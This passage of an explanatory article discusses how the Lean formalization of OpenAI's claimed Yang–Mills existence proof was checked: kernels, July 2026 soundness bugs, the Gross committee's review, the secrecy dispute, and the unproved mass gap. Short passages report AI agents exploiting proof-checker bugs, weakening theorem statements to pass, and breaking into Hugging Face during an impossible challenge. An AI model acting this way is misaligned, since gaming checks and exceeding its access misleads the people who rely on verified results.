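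Comparator, a tool from the Lean developers, is more thorough. The reader supplies a list of permitted axioms and a challenge file that states the expected theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted project in a sandbox, checks that it proves the same theorem with the same definitions and no other axioms, and then checks the proof with the kernel. This exposes a redefined equals sign, for example, unless the challenge file redefines it in the same way. Someone still has to read the challenge file, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

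Both tools normally use Lean's own kernel and therefore share its bugs. A separate kernel avoids this. Lean can export a proof, together with everything it uses from Mathlib, as a long list of elementary definitions and theorems that another program can check. The best-known is nanoda, written in Rust. Another kernel, written in Lean itself, can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than Lean's own kernel.

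These kernels need testing too, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, gives them valid proofs to accept and flawed ones to reject. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 flawed proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. Rejecting the flawed proofs matters more to a reader who wants to catch bad proofs, because wrongly rejecting a valid one only wastes time.

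#### Two kernel bugs in July 2026

Lean's developers fixed two serious kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could use this bug to make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug created no new danger, because metaprograms running alongside the kernel could already bypass its checks in simpler ways. Comparator was not affected.

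The second bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. The conjecture is that, from any positive whole number, one always reaches 1 by halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof was invalid because it relied on the kernel's failure to check some of the information supplied with certain types whose definitions refer to themselves. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

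Comparator could not catch this bug because the flaw remained in the exported proof, which the same kernel then checked again. nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second kernel therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against someone who studies both programs. According to Lean's later summary of these fixes, comparator misses some of the bugs unless an external checker also runs.

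Such bugs matter more when AI agents write the proofs. An agent trained to get Lean to accept its proofs may use any method that works, including exploiting a bug, and a single exploited bug among thousands of lemmas would invalidate the whole proof.

#### A complete check of another proof

On 5 December 2026, the website Go Check Yourself published an audit that applied most of this procedure to a claimed proof that P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof* (2026) reports that the code compiled in a sandbox and that `leanchecker` accepted all 25 modules. The auditors found no `sorry` and no extra axioms in the 2,757 declarations they examined. The proofs were valid, but the theorems do not imply that P = NP. They guarantee an answer only if a certain limit can grow with the size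 of the problem, and the proposed fast method fixes that limit at four.

### A conditional result that lists its assumptions

Unproved assumptions are acceptable in a formalization if readers can find them. Douglas (2026), in *seiberg-witten*, shows how to make them easy to find when formalizing a result close to Yang–Mills theory.

In 1994, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found an exact description of the low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric version of SU(2) Yang–Mills theory, in which additional particles accompany the gauge field. Their argument assumes that the quantum theory exists, so it is not a mathematical proof. Douglas therefore wrote down the physical assumptions and used Lean to prove that the solution follows from them.

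These eight assumptions are named H0 to H7. H2, for example, connects the singular points of the low-energy description with charged particles becoming massless. H6 specifies how the theory behaves when the force is weak, and H7 describes how the theory changes with its basic energy scale.

The eight are definitions and structures, not axioms, and each appears among the hypotheses of every theorem that needs it. This limits the damage if one is wrong. If two of them contradict each other, only theorems that state both as hypotheses are affected. With contradictory axioms the damage would be harder to see, because a later theorem could use both, and so be worthless, without mentioning either in its statement.

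The arrangement also shows what each assumption contributes. For example, the solution contains one pair of points at which magnetically charged particles become massless. A counting argument alone would allow 1, 7, 13 or more pairs, in steps of six, but adding assumption H7 leaves only one possible pair.

Douglas uses axioms for several classical results that he had not proved in Lean. The theorem that the solution is unique assumes two facts about a covering space, and the explicit formula for the coupling assumes a theorem of Jacobi on elliptic functions. An extension to SU(N) depends on a much bigger axiom, `periodRigidityAxiom`, which Douglas describes as future work. A stored file lists the axioms each theorem depends on, and a script reports any change. Nine sets of numerical tests, with 278 checks in total, compare the formulas with independent calculations.

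On 7 July 2026, comparator confirmed the lists for the main SU(2) results. The run used a stand-in for the sandbox, which matters little when an author tests his own code. Three weeks later, the developers fixed the bug that comparator could not catch, so the run would be worth repeating with a newer release.

OpenAI's theorem cannot rely on physical postulates in this way, because it is meant to construct the quantum theory and so cannot assume any part of it.

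### Results for the Yang–Mills code

The committee has published little about how it carried out these checks. In the statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues treat the validity of the formal proof as something "a computer settles" and concentrate on its meaning. Antipov reports that, besides the check in Lean, the experts examined the formulations, the dependencies and how the code works. Apart from Lean, the only tool he names is Astra, the OpenAI model that helped the experts study the code.

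The statements of 3 and 25 November do not say who built the code, on what machine, or how long the build took. They do not list the final theorem's axioms or mention an independent kernel. Neither the statements nor Antipov describes a rebuild by anyone outside the committee.

There are still good reasons to expect the code to pass. Douglas had already used `#print axioms` and comparator on his own projects, so the committee knew how to look for hidden assumptions. OpenAI had prepared earlier releases for comparator. The code has been public for more than three weeks. Lean users took less than an hour to report that Washburn's code did not compile, and people would probably have quickly noticed a similar failure in a far more famous proof.

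The build may not need exceptional hardware. If the rule-of-thumb estimate of about 230,000 lines is roughly right, the code is less than a fiftieth the size of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Memory use also depends on how the agents wrote the proofs, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The July kernel bugs should not be a problem if the project uses Lean 4.32.2 or later. According to DoNews, the formalization was finished on 16 October, 11 weeks after that release, but large projects often stay on an older version to avoid repairing code that an update breaks. The repository's `lean-toolchain` file should show which version it uses. If that version is older than 4.32.2, a reader can export the proof and check it with a current version of nanoda.

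## Checking that the theorem proved is the one announced

When OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October 2026, the Lean proof was ten days old, and the five members of the Gross committee were the only people outside the company who could read it. They had to check whether the theorem was about quantum Yang–Mills theory, and at first it did not quite qualify. The construction was sound, but the committee needed a stronger theorem to show what OpenAI had constructed.

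### How the committee worked

According to 4gravitons, OpenAI approached David Gross, who assembled the team. Its members later wrote that they "had neither expected nor solicited" the claim. DoNews reports that OpenAI asked each group of shepherds to understand the proof, verify it, explain it in a form people can follow, check which earlier work it uses, and decide how to release it. The Gross committee therefore had the jobs of a journal's referees, who judge a paper, and its editor, who decides whether to publish it. Authors can usually post a manuscript online while a journal considers it, but OpenAI did not post this one.

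The committee started with the narrowest claim, the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which KITP calls a "subproblem" of the whole project. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for that subproblem and that the work was going well. They attached the committee's rules and procedures and promised a full day's notice before any release, which they gave a week later.

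| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result but does not publish the proof |
| 3 November | The committee hopes to release the Lean proof the following week |
| 9 November | The committee announces the release |
| 10 November | The Lean proof and the committee's positive assessment go online |
| 25 November | The committee releases all its other OpenAI material, marked as unassessed |

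The release of 10 November was incomplete. It probably lacked the written proof, since Lausson had reported five days earlier that this would have to wait. For the next 15 days, outsiders could run the code but had no prose to compare it with.

### Comparing the code with the prose and the textbooks

The committee compared the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one. A reader who compares the two proofs will notice if the written one establishes more than the code does. But if both use the same weak definition, only a comparison with the standard definition will reveal the problem.

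Reading two definitions side by side is one way to compare them. A stricter way is to prove in Lean that they agree. For example, `IsEven n` meant earlier that n = 2k for some natural number k. Another author might say instead that n leaves no remainder when divided by 2. This theorem shows that the definitions are equivalent:

```lean
theorem isEven_iff (n : Nat) : IsEven n ↔ n % 2 = 0 := by
  constructor
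  · intro h
    obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
    omega
  · intro h
    exact ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩
```

If the definition of `IsEven` used `k` instead of `2 * k`, 1 would count as even although it leaves a remainder when divided by 2, and Lean would reject the proof. This check can miss a mistake only if both authors made mistakes with the same effect.

The committee was well placed to do this for the lattice part of OpenAI's work, because Douglas and Rajasekaran had already defined Wilson's lattice theory in *lgt*. A Lean theorem equating their lattice action with OpenAI's would show that OpenAI's starting point matches an independent definition. The committee did not mention such a theorem in its statements of 3 and 25 November. For the theory in continuous spacetime, there was no reliable Lean definition to compare with, so the committee had to rely much more on its own reading and on Jaffe's knowledge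 of what the Clay problem requires.

### What the formal statement has to specify

The exact wording of the formal theorem is in the Lean files, which the committee has put on GitHub. The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November do not quote the theorem or list the gauge groups it covers and the quantities it constructs. How much the theorem proves depends mainly on four parts of its wording.

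The first thing to check is which gauge groups the theorem covers, because "pure Yang–Mills theory exists" could describe a result for one group or for many. The Clay problem asks for a theory for every compact simple group. A theorem about SU(N) for every N would cover the groups physicists use most but omit infinitely many others, such as the rotation groups of higher-dimensional spaces. A theorem about SU(2) alone would be much weaker still.

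The order of "for every" and "there is" matters in what the theorem says about spacetime. "For every finite box, there is a theory in that box" does not imply "there is a theory on all of four-dimensional space", because the theories in different boxes may be unrelated. DoNews reports that the proof reaches infinite space. Antipov's caveat that the work does not show the infinite-volume limit to be unique fits that account, since it would make little sense if the proof stopped at a finite box.

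The theorem must also specify its observables, the quantities whose correlations it constructs. A theory with only one observable may be a small part of Yang–Mills theory. For example, correlations of Tr F² alone describe how the field's strength varies from place to place but omit most of the information about its direction.

Finally, a reader should check whether Wilson's lattice theory appears in the theorem's statement or only in its proof. This is easy to overlook, because a proof may use the lattice for thousands of lines and still establish a statement that doesn't involve it. The kernel checks that the proof is valid, but nothing in the proof adds to the theorem's meaning.

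### How a valid theorem can be a bit too weak

In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed.

A misstated theorem does no lasting harm if it is false, because nobody can prove it and anyone who tries will find the mistake. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem without the requirement that the numbers be positive, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A version that required positive numbers but covered only exponents divisible by four would be true, and would follow from a case that Fermat himself proved. A file that called this version Fermat's Last Theorem would compile without a warning.

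For existence theorems there is another way to prove too little. These two theorems have the same proof:

```lean
theorem weak : ∃ n : Nat, n > 5 := ⟨8, by decide⟩

theorem stronger : ∃ n : Nat, n > 5 ∧ n % 2 = 0 := ⟨8, by decide⟩
```

Both proofs use the number 8. But `weak` states only that some number is greater than 5, which 7 would also prove. Someone who has only the statement of `weak` can't deduce that the number is even, although the author clearly had an even number in mind. The author can fix this by adding the missing condition, as in `stronger`, and 8 still works.

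OpenAI's first theorem may have had a gap of this kind. The committee criticized what the theorem established about the theory and did not mention any change to the construction. If the construction stayed the same, it already had the properties that the tests required, and the original theorem did not state enough of them. The words "a bit" also suggest that the gap was subtle, because the committee would presumably have described the problem more harshly if an ordinary free field satisfied the first theorem.

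AI systems could easily produce theorems with such gaps. 4gravitons warns that a model is more likely to cheat when its users give it a problem it cannot yet solve. It mentions an impossible hacking challenge that led AI agents to break into the website Hugging Face. If the same agents write both the definitions and the proof, they can make the task easier by leaving out a requirement, deliberately or by accident. In this case OpenAI's construction met the stronger requirements, so the weak theorem did not hide a failed construction.

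In its statement of 25 November, the committee did not describe its tests or say whether they are Lean theorems. It called OpenAI's formal theorem "the test of its claim" and its own additions "stronger tests", which suggests that the additions are stronger formal theorems. If so, the kernel can decide whether the submission passes, and anyone can repeat the check. But the tests could also include arguments on paper about what the definitions mean, which other experts would have to read and judge. The committee also did not say who proved that the submission passes, though for Lean theorems this would not affect their validity.

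### Why a single test might not be enough

The committee wrote of "tests" in the plural. Some standard ways to recognize Yang–Mills theory, though not the committee's own list, illustrate why one test might not be enough.

A theory without interactions can satisfy two of the conditions discussed earlier at once: the field that plays the role of Tr F² is not Gaussian, and its correlation at distance r grows like 1/(r⁸ (ln(1/rΛ))²) as r goes to zero.

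To construct it, take infinitely many independent free fields φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … with larger and larger masses, and add them with weights:

φ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + c₃φ₃ + …

Because the fields are independent, the correlation of φ is

C(r) = c₁²C₁(r) + c₂²C₂(r) + c₃²C₃(r) + …,

where C₁, C₂ and so on are the correlations of the separate fields. Each of them satisfies reflection positivity, and so does their sum, since adding non-negative numbers gives a non-negative number. Physicists call φ a generalized free field.

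In four dimensions, the correlation of a free field grows like 1/r² at short distances, and so does that of any finite sum of free fields. The correlation C(r) of an infinite sum φ can grow faster, and suitable weights make it grow like 1/(r⁴ ln(1/rΛ)). Let ψ be the square of φ with its average subtracted. Its correlation is 2C(r)², which grows like 1/(r⁸ (ln(1/rΛ))²), as the second condition requires. ψ also meets the first condition, because the square of a Gaussian field is not Gaussian. It has a mass gap too, because the lightest of the free fields has a positive mass.

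One way to exclude ψ is to require a stress tensor, the field for energy and momentum. Each free field has one, but the fluctuations of independent fields add up, so the total for infinitely many fields is infinite. The strength of the stress tensor's correlation at short distances can also be used to count the particles in the theory. If a scalar field contributes 1, each kind of gluon contributes 12, so SU(3) Yang–Mills theory has a total of 96. A quark contributes 6 for each of its three colours, so adding one kind of quark raises the total to 114.

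| Condition | A theory it excludes | A theory it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The field is not Gaussian | One free field | Eight copies of electromagnetism |
| The correlation of Tr F² has the predicted leading form | Eight copies of electromagnetism | The generalized free field's square, ψ |
| A stress tensor exists | ψ | Eight copies of electromagnetism |
| The stress tensor's correlation has a strength of 96 | SU(3) theory with quarks | Eight copies of electromagnetism |

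Together, the four conditions exclude every wrong theory in the table. Some theory outside the table, other than SU(3) Yang–Mills, might still satisfy them, so a sensible set of tests would also require a link to Wilson's lattice theory.

### Astra's part in the review

According to Antipov, the reviewers admitted that they did not fully understand the work and used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code. They therefore relied partly on help from the company whose claim they were judging.

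How much this matters depends on what Astra did. If Astra wrote a Lean proof that the construction passes a stronger test, nobody needs to trust Astra, because the kernel checks the proof. The same is true if Astra found a flaw. For example, if it suggested that a free field satisfies OpenAI's theorem, the committee could ask for a Lean proof of that, and once the kernel accepted it, the flaw would be certain.

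If the committee asked Astra whether a definition is the standard one and Astra said yes, the Lean kernel could not check that answer. Astra may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof, since one company trained both. It wrote some of the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof and may have done so for Yang–Mills, though OpenAI has not said that it did. Astra's summary of the definitions could also mislead the committee if it described what the code was supposed to define and missed a small difference in what it actually defines.

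The review's findings are some evidence that the committee did not simply accept such reassurance. It found that the theorem was too weak and that the manuscript did not properly credit earlier work, and OpenAI would have preferred neither finding. But the committee may still have missed other gaps.

The committee may also have had a practical reason to use Astra. The code was confidential until 10 November, and using another company's model would have meant sharing the code with that company. Anthropic would have been an especially awkward choice because one of its employees was working on the same problem. Now that the code is public, anyone can ask another company's model to look for a theory that satisfies the formal statement but is not Yang–Mills theory. Finding one would prove that the formal statement does not express the announced theorem, but a failed search would be only weak evidence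 that it does.

The members' incomplete understanding of the proof is less worrying than it sounds, because judging what a theorem means requires understanding its statement and definitions but not its proof. For example, someone who knows what prime numbers are can understand the claim that there are infinitely many without knowing how to prove it. The Yang–Mills case is less clear because the definitions may include parts of the construction, such as how the coupling changes with the lattice spacing. If so, the committee would have to understand those parts in detail. Antipov does not say which parts the members had not understood.

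### The dispute over withholding the proof

Antipov reports that some mathematicians criticized the secrecy because it prevented independent checks. The day after the announcement, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence objected that there was no scientific reason to wait. By 5 November, Lausson described the committee as under pressure from mathematicians, and on 10 November wrote of weeks of frustration.

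The critics have a strong case because OpenAI announced the result before anyone could check it. Authors often keep a proof private while trusted colleagues look for mistakes, but they usually keep the result private too. OpenAI got publicity and a public claim to priority on 26 October, while other researchers, including Sussman and Alpöge, could neither test the proof nor build on it. The committee could not have prevented the announcement on its own, and OpenAI could have published its material at any time, so the company shares responsibility for the delay.

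The committee defended itself on 25 November, acknowledging "good arguments on both sides". It wanted a policy it could apply to anyone, and thought it was responsible for checking an important, unsolicited claim before distributing it. It argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed the value of checking first. A short hold let it release the code with an account of what the proof does and does not establish. It cited as a precedent arXiv, where physicists post new papers and moderators examine submissions for a few days.

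The comparison with arXiv's moderation delay is limited. The committee kept the Lean proof private for 15 days after the announcement and the rest for 30. An author waiting for arXiv's moderators can also send the paper to anyone. The committee seems to have recognized part of the problem, because it now recommends a "short, fixed period", whereas on 3 November it said only that it hoped to release the code the next week.

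#### Two releases without a hold

OpenAI's papers from October show the risks of publishing immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers claimed progress on 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours because of errors. Xena adds that the three had no Lean code and shared a sign error. A review before publication might have caught the error, but three out of 722 papers is a small fraction, and OpenAI withdrew them quickly.

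A more striking comparison is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

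Mathlib already contained this statement of the hypothesis:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is defined in Lean as the statement that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6, … nor the exceptional point 1, then the real part of s is ½. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before Alpöge released his proof, so the community only had to confirm that he had proved it.

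Mathlib had no definition of Yang–Mills theory. Dozens of volunteers could have compiled OpenAI's code within a day of the announcement, but they would still have had to decide whether its theorem was strong enough. This supports the committee's claim that its job was unusually hard, but it does not show that the job required secrecy, because outside experts could have read the definitions at the same time.

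#### Everything becomes public

The committee decided that the group applying a policy on delaying releases should not also set it. It called for an open discussion among physicists, preferably organized by a professional society, and promised that it would not delay any release before that discussion took place. On 25 November it therefore published all the remaining OpenAI material as received. It marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it knew of, and stressed that the release was not an endorsement.

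This arrangement seems better than a hold, because readers can start checking at once and the label tells them that the committee has not finished. But people may misunderstand the label. Lausson (2026), in *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ*, put it in the headline of an article about OpenAI's claim to have proved Yang–Mills. The committee had already checked the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory and reported on it, but someone who saw only the headline could conclude that it had not assessed any of the proofs. The label applies to the remaining proofs, which probably include the written one, so the formal and informal versions of the same result may now have different statuses.

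Other researchers who have sent the committee their own work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory can publish it whenever they like. The committee plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings where researchers can try to understand the proofs.

Late on 25 November, theHigherGeometer quoted a critic who had looked through OpenAI's "unified completion of the Standard Model" on the day it came out. The critic objected that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model, and so has nothing to do with that model. The objection does not affect the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, but it raises the same question the committee had faced, whether the mathematics matches its description.

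## What the formal proof leaves unproved

The theorem the Gross committee reviewed establishes that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Nobody has proved that the theory has a mass gap, and Antipov reports that OpenAI's work does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. OpenAI's claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model need separate proofs, which the committee has released but not assessed.

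### What a mass gap is

Let H be the energy operator of a quantum theory, with the vacuum at energy zero. The spectrum of H is the set of energies the theory allows. The theory has a mass gap if the vacuum is the only state of energy zero and, for some Δ > 0, the spectrum contains nothing strictly between 0 and Δ. The condition on the spectrum is short in Lean:

```lean
def HasGap (energies : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
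  ∃ Δ : ℝ, 0 < Δ ∧ ∀ E ∈ energies, E = 0 ∨ Δ ≤ E
```

The size of the gap is the largest Δ for which the Hamiltonian has no spectrum between 0 and Δ. Jaffe and Witten require it to be finite, since otherwise a theory with no states except the vacuum would qualify.

In units where the speed of light is 1, a particle of mass m and momentum p has energy √(m² + p²), so it can have any energy from m upwards. The gap is therefore the mass of the lightest particle in the theory. If that particle is massless, the range of energies starts at zero and there is no gap.

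The classical Yang–Mills equations describe waves that travel at the speed of light, like massless particles, so any mass gap has to come from the quantum theory. Physicists expect gluons to bind into massive particles called glueballs. In computer simulations of the SU(3) theory, the lightest glueball has a mass of about 1.7 GeV, nearly twice that of a proton.

#### How a gap affects correlations

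Take an expression A built from field values, subtract its average, and let ψ be the corresponding vector in the Hilbert space. Shifting A by a distance τ acts on ψ as e^(−τH), so the correlation between A's mirror image and the shifted A is

C(τ) = ⟨ψ, e^(−τH) ψ⟩ = ∫ e^(−Eτ) dρ(E),

where ρ gives the weight of each energy in ψ. If all these energies are at least Δ, then C(τ) is at most e^(−Δτ) C(0). A mass gap therefore makes correlations decay exponentially.

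The argument also works in reverse. Suppose ψ has weight w > 0 at energies up to some E₁ < Δ. Then C(τ) is at least w e^(−E₁τ), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of e^(−Δτ). So if the correlations of all observables decay at least as fast as e^(−Δτ), there are no energies between 0 and Δ. Checking Tr F² alone would not be enough, because a lighter particle might appear only in the correlations of a different observable.

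With a gap of 1.7 GeV, correlations shrink by a factor of about 5,500 with every femtometre of distance, which is slightly more than the radius of a proton. From 10 to 20 femtometres, they shrink by a factor of about 10³⁷. In electromagnetism, which has no gap, the correlation of the squared field strength falls as 1/r⁸, so it shrinks by a factor of only 256 from 10 to 20 femtometres.

### Why constructing the theory does not give a gap

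The usual axioms allow theories without a mass gap. For example, the massless free field in four dimensions has a correlation proportional to 1/r². This goes to zero at large distances, so the field satisfies clustering, but its particles can have arbitrarily little energy.

Knowing how a theory behaves at short distances does not help much either, because light particles may contribute very little there. Suppose that

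C(τ) = e^(−τ) + 0.01 e^(−τ/10).

The second term is about 2.5% of the first at τ = 1 but 81 times the first at τ = 10, where it alone determines the gap.

A gap can also disappear when the region becomes infinite. In a box of side ℓ with opposite faces joined, a moving photon has a wavelength of at most ℓ and therefore an energy of at least 2π/ℓ. That minimum is 0.63 for ℓ = 10 and 0.0063 for ℓ = 1,000. It is positive in every box, but no single positive Δ is a lower bound for all boxes, and electromagnetism in infinite space has no gap. A proof of a gap in Yang–Mills theory would need one positive Δ that is a lower bound for every sufficiently large box.

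The continuum limit causes a similar problem. To keep the physical gap fixed as the lattice spacing a shrinks, the decay rate per grid step must shrink in proportion. For SU(3), the one-loop formula gives

aΛ = e^(−7.18/g²).

At g² = 0.1 this is about 7 × 10⁻³². As g goes to zero, it shrinks faster than any power of g, so every coefficient in its expansion in powers of g is zero. A calculation that uses only such powers cannot detect the gap, however many terms it includes. The block method relies on these expansions, and physicists expect the gap to arise at distances where the method does not work.

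The lattice gap in *lgt* does not establish a gap in the continuum theory, because the theorem covers only strong coupling. Antipov notes that experiments and simulations provide evidence for a continuum gap, but they do not prove it.

OpenAI's result does not earn the Clay prize, which also requires proof of a mass gap. Someone could complete the solution by proving a gap for the theory OpenAI constructed. They could also start from a different construction, but would then have to prove existence for that one too. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a complete solution must be published, remain in print for two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians.

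### Why the infinite-volume limit may not be unique

A theory in infinite space is a limit of theories in larger and larger boxes. That limit might depend on which boxes one uses and what happens at their edges, as it can in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet.

Each point of a square grid has a spin s of +1 or −1. The probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(βΣss′), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. At low temperature, where β is large, neighbouring spins tend to agree.

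Let β = 1, and fix all the spins at the edge of a box at +1. If the spin at the centre is −1, a closed loop around it must separate opposite spins. Flipping every spin inside a loop of length ℓ makes the configuration e^(2ℓ) times as likely, so any particular loop of that length has a probability of at most e^(−2ℓ). At most (ℓ/2)3^(ℓ−1) such loops surround the centre. Adding up the possible lengths 4, 6, 8, … gives

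54e⁻⁸ + 729e⁻¹² + 8748e⁻¹⁶ + … ≈ 0.024.

The central spin therefore has at most a 2.4% chance of being −1, however large the box is. As the box grows, the spin's average approaches about 0.999, by a formula Yang published in 1952. If the edge spins are −1 instead, the average approaches about −0.999.

Now suppose the edges are +1 for boxes of even size and −1 for boxes of odd size. The average at the centre keeps jumping between positive and negative values, but the even boxes have a limit and so do the odd ones. These Lean definitions distinguish a limit of the whole sequence from a limit of some of its terms:

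```lean
open Filter Topology

def HasLimit (S : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ s : ℝ, Tendsto S atTop (𝓝 s)

def HasSubsequenceLimit (S : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ s : ℝ, ∃ φ : ℕ → ℕ, StrictMono φ ∧ Tendsto (S ∘ φ) atTop (𝓝 s)
```

Here `S n` is the average at the centre of the box of size n, and `φ` selects an infinite subsequence of boxes. The alternating boxes satisfy only `HasSubsequenceLimit`. A compactness argument proves this weaker property, which may be enough for an existence theorem because a single limit gives a theory.

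#### Uniqueness, the vacuum and the gap

A unique infinite-volume limit is different from a unique vacuum. In the Ising model, each of the two limits with fixed edge spins satisfies clustering, the condition that corresponds to a single vacuum. Joining opposite sides of the box produces a third limit, an equal mixture of those two. The average spin is then zero, but even very distant spins almost always agree, so clustering fails.

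A gap also doesn't guarantee uniqueness. At β = 1, the two limits with fixed edges differ, yet correlations around the average decay exponentially in both. At the critical value, β ≈ 0.44, the limit is unique but has no gap, because correlations decay only as r^(−1/4).

Dobrushin's method can prove both properties at strong coupling, because the influence of the edge also shrinks by a factor α < 1 with each step, whatever the values at the edge. With α = ½, about a millionth of the influence remains after 20 steps. Nobody has a comparable bound for Yang–Mills theory at the weak couplings needed for the continuum limit.

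#### What this leaves open for Yang–Mills theory

Physicists generally expect pure Yang–Mills theory without a topological term to have one infinite-volume limit. If it had several, they could agree at short distances but have different glueball masses, and one might have a mass gap while another did not. The two Ising limits describe the same physics because flipping every spin turns one into the other, but some other lattice models have limits with different energies.

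The existence theorem holds whether or not the limit is unique. The committee did not mention uniqueness in its statements of 3 and 25 November, so they do not confirm Antipov's report. He also writes that the positive assessment of 10 November pointed out several unresolved questions, and uniqueness may have been one of them.

### Quantum chromodynamics

Quantum chromodynamics adds quarks to the SU(3) gauge field. On a lattice, one can integrate over the quark variables exactly. For six kinds of quark, this changes the weight of a gauge configuration U from e^(−S(U)) to

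e^(−S(U)) det(D(U) + m₁) ⋯ det(D(U) + m₆),

where m₁ to m₆ are the quark masses and D(U) describes how quarks move through the gauge field.

Each determinant depends on all the links at once, whereas the original weight is a product of factors for single plaquettes. In some lattice versions a determinant can also be negative, and then the weights are not probabilities. A proof that includes quarks has to control these effects at every scale. Quarks also weaken asymptotic freedom. With f kinds of quark, the 11N in the one-loop formula becomes 11N − 2f, which for SU(3) with six kinds is 21 instead of 33. A proof for the pure theory therefore does not automatically extend to quantum chromodynamics.

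A theory with quarks could exist without a mass gap. That should be the case if at least two kinds of quark have exactly zero mass, because physicists would then expect some of the particles made from them, called pions, to be massless as well.

### Completions of the Standard Model

The Standard Model also includes the electroweak force and the Higgs field, which are harder to define at arbitrarily short distances. The hypercharge part of the electroweak force grows stronger as distances shrink and, in the leading approximation, becomes infinitely strong at an energy of about 10⁴¹ GeV. The Higgs field interacts with itself much like the scalar field that becomes Gaussian in the continuum limit.

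A completion is a larger theory that remains well defined at short distances and behaves like the Standard Model at the energies physicists can reach. DoNews describes OpenAI's version as a grand unified theory. Such a theory combines the strong and electroweak forces in one gauge group, so hypercharge need not be a separate force at short distances. To support OpenAI's description, a proof must show that the larger theory exists and reproduces the Standard Model's particles and forces.

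The objection that theHigherGeometer quoted, that the construction has no Higgs field, concerns this second requirement. It is serious but may not be decisive, because in some theories the Higgs particle is made of other particles and has no field of its own in the basic equations. To answer the objection this way, OpenAI would have to show that its construction produces such a particle.

OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, published on 15 November 2026, presents a different result.

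### The status of the wider claims

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues refer to "various Lean proofs" in the released material without saying which claims the proofs cover. The proofs may all concern the pure theory, or some may concern quantum chromodynamics or the Standard Model. If some do, it is unclear from the statement what they establish about those wider claims.

The committee included the problems it knew of with the released items but did not describe them in its statement. The statement describes only two shortcomings, both concerning the first submission, on the pure theory. The committee promised further assessments, but none had appeared by 5 December.

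If Lean proofs of the wider claims exist, their definitions will be harder to check than those for the pure theory because they must also describe quarks. The definition of a completion must also connect it to the Standard Model.

The table lists the status of each claim as of 5 December 2026.

| Claim | Lean proof | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | Yes | Formally proved and reviewed |
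| The written proof for the pure theory is correct at every step | Only where the code follows the same argument | Informal, and probably unassessed |
| Quantum chromodynamics exists | Unknown | Unassessed: either formally proved or informal only |
| A completion of the Standard Model exists | Unknown | Unassessed: either formally proved or informal only |
| Pure Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap | No | Not claimed |
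| The infinite-volume limit is unique | No, according to Antipov | Not claimed |
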